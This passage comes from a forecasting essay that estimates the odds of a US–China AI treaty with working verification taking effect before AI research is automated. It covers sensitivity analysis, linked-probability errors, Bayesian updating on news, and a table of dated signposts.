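These percentages are only illustrative because they depend on a forecast by 22 people and a guess about institutions. The zeros apply only to rules that need special equipment, not to shutdowns or limits on the number of chips.

The column for five years from joining is closest to the present situation, because no government appears to have begun a serious effort. If the deadline were January 2040, the chance in that column would be 13%. A forecaster who is unsure about the deadline can average over several dates, and giving 40% weight to January 2029 and 20% each to 2033, 2035 and 2040 produces an overall chance of about 5%.

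That figure covers only treaties that come with working verification equipment. It is so small that adding a 5% chance that the two countries' own laws would be enough, without a treaty, would double the total. Plan A gives domestic regulation without a deal an 8–25% chance of happening, but most of those laws would be American and might not bind Chinese developers.

### Which input matters most

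The next table starts from the 8% result and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Deadline of January 2029 | 0% |
| Deadline of January 2033 | 3% |
| Chance of a treaty by 2035 is 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a treaty by 2035 is 50% | 16% |
| Chance that the institutions work is 25% | 4% |
| Chance that the institutions work is 75% | 12% |
| Verification takes two years | 11% |
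| Verification work begins in January 2027 | 13% |

The forecast depends most on the deadline, because an early one leaves no chance of workable governance. The chance of a treaty matters next most. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the result, so the least certain one has the largest effect, and reasonable people could put the chance of a treaty at 10% or 50%.

If the deadline is January 2033, however, starting verification work in January 2027 raises the forecast from 3% to 11%. The chance of a treaty would have to quadruple to produce the same improvement. Either government could begin much of this work without the other's consent, which makes it an unusually easy way to improve the odds.

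### Errors in combining the steps

Adding up steps that can happen at the same time makes the forecast too late. The median agreement took about six years to negotiate and one to ratify. Adding five years for verification and four for an inspectorate gives about 16 years, or 2043 counting from January 2027. If engineers and inspectors prepared during the negotiations, the treaty could start working in 2034.

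Forecasters often underestimate the chance of success by treating linked steps as independent. Suppose someone gives a treaty, working verification and effective institutions a 30% chance each, and multiplies them to get just under 3%. But governments that cared enough to sign a treaty would probably also pay for inspectors. If the chance of each later step rises to 70% once there is a treaty, the chance of all three is about 15%.

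Some links lower the estimate instead. Rapid progress in AI could frighten governments into signing a treaty, but it would also bring the deadline forward. A treaty that followed an accident in 2028 might take effect just as companies automated their research. The calculation above assumes that the treaty's date and the deadline are unrelated, so it may be too optimistic.

Treating a signed treaty as a working one causes the largest error. In October 2025, the estimated chance of a signed treaty before 2035 was 40%, five times the 8% calculated for a treaty that works by then.

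### Signs that should change the estimate

News should raise the forecast only if it is more likely when a treaty is coming than when one isn't. The 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 is equivalent to odds of 16 to 84. If the two governments let each other's engineers examine a verification device, a forecaster might consider that four times as likely if a treaty is coming than if one isn't. The odds would then become 64 to 84, or a 43% chance. Another joint statement in favour of human control might be only 1.2 times as likely, since leaders make such statements anyway, and would raise the chance from 16% to 19%.

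Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

| Date | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026, G20 summit | A written text on AI that includes checks | Only another spoken understanding |
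| 10 January 2027, end of the trade truce | The two countries extend it | It lapses and the dispute over chips gets worse |
| Mid-2027 | Both countries make companies report serious AI incidents and agree on when to warn each other | One country learns of the other's next serious incident from the press |
| End of 2027 | A government pays for verification prototypes and invites outsiders to break them | Nobody has started, so the earliest date for a five-year effort slips to January 2033 |
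| End of 2028 | The dialogue has led to visits by inspectors | The dialogue has produced only guidelines, or has stopped |
| January 2029 | The next US president keeps and extends what Trump agreed | The next president drops it |

The estimated deadline should change with evidence of AI progress. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, the forecast should put most of the probability on the earliest deadline. If they still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, governments have more time, but that doesn't help much unless they have spent the previous two years preparing.

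Suppose that in January 2029 AI research still isn't automated, there is no treaty, and nobody has begun work on verification. The earliest deadline would no longer apply, leaving 2033, 2035 and 2040 with equal weight. A five-year effort could no longer meet the 2033 deadline, and a treaty would have to come within a year to meet the 2035 one. The overall chance would be about 4%, slightly lower than today's 5%, even though AI had arrived later than many people feared. If work on verification had been under way since January 2027, the chance would be at least 7%.
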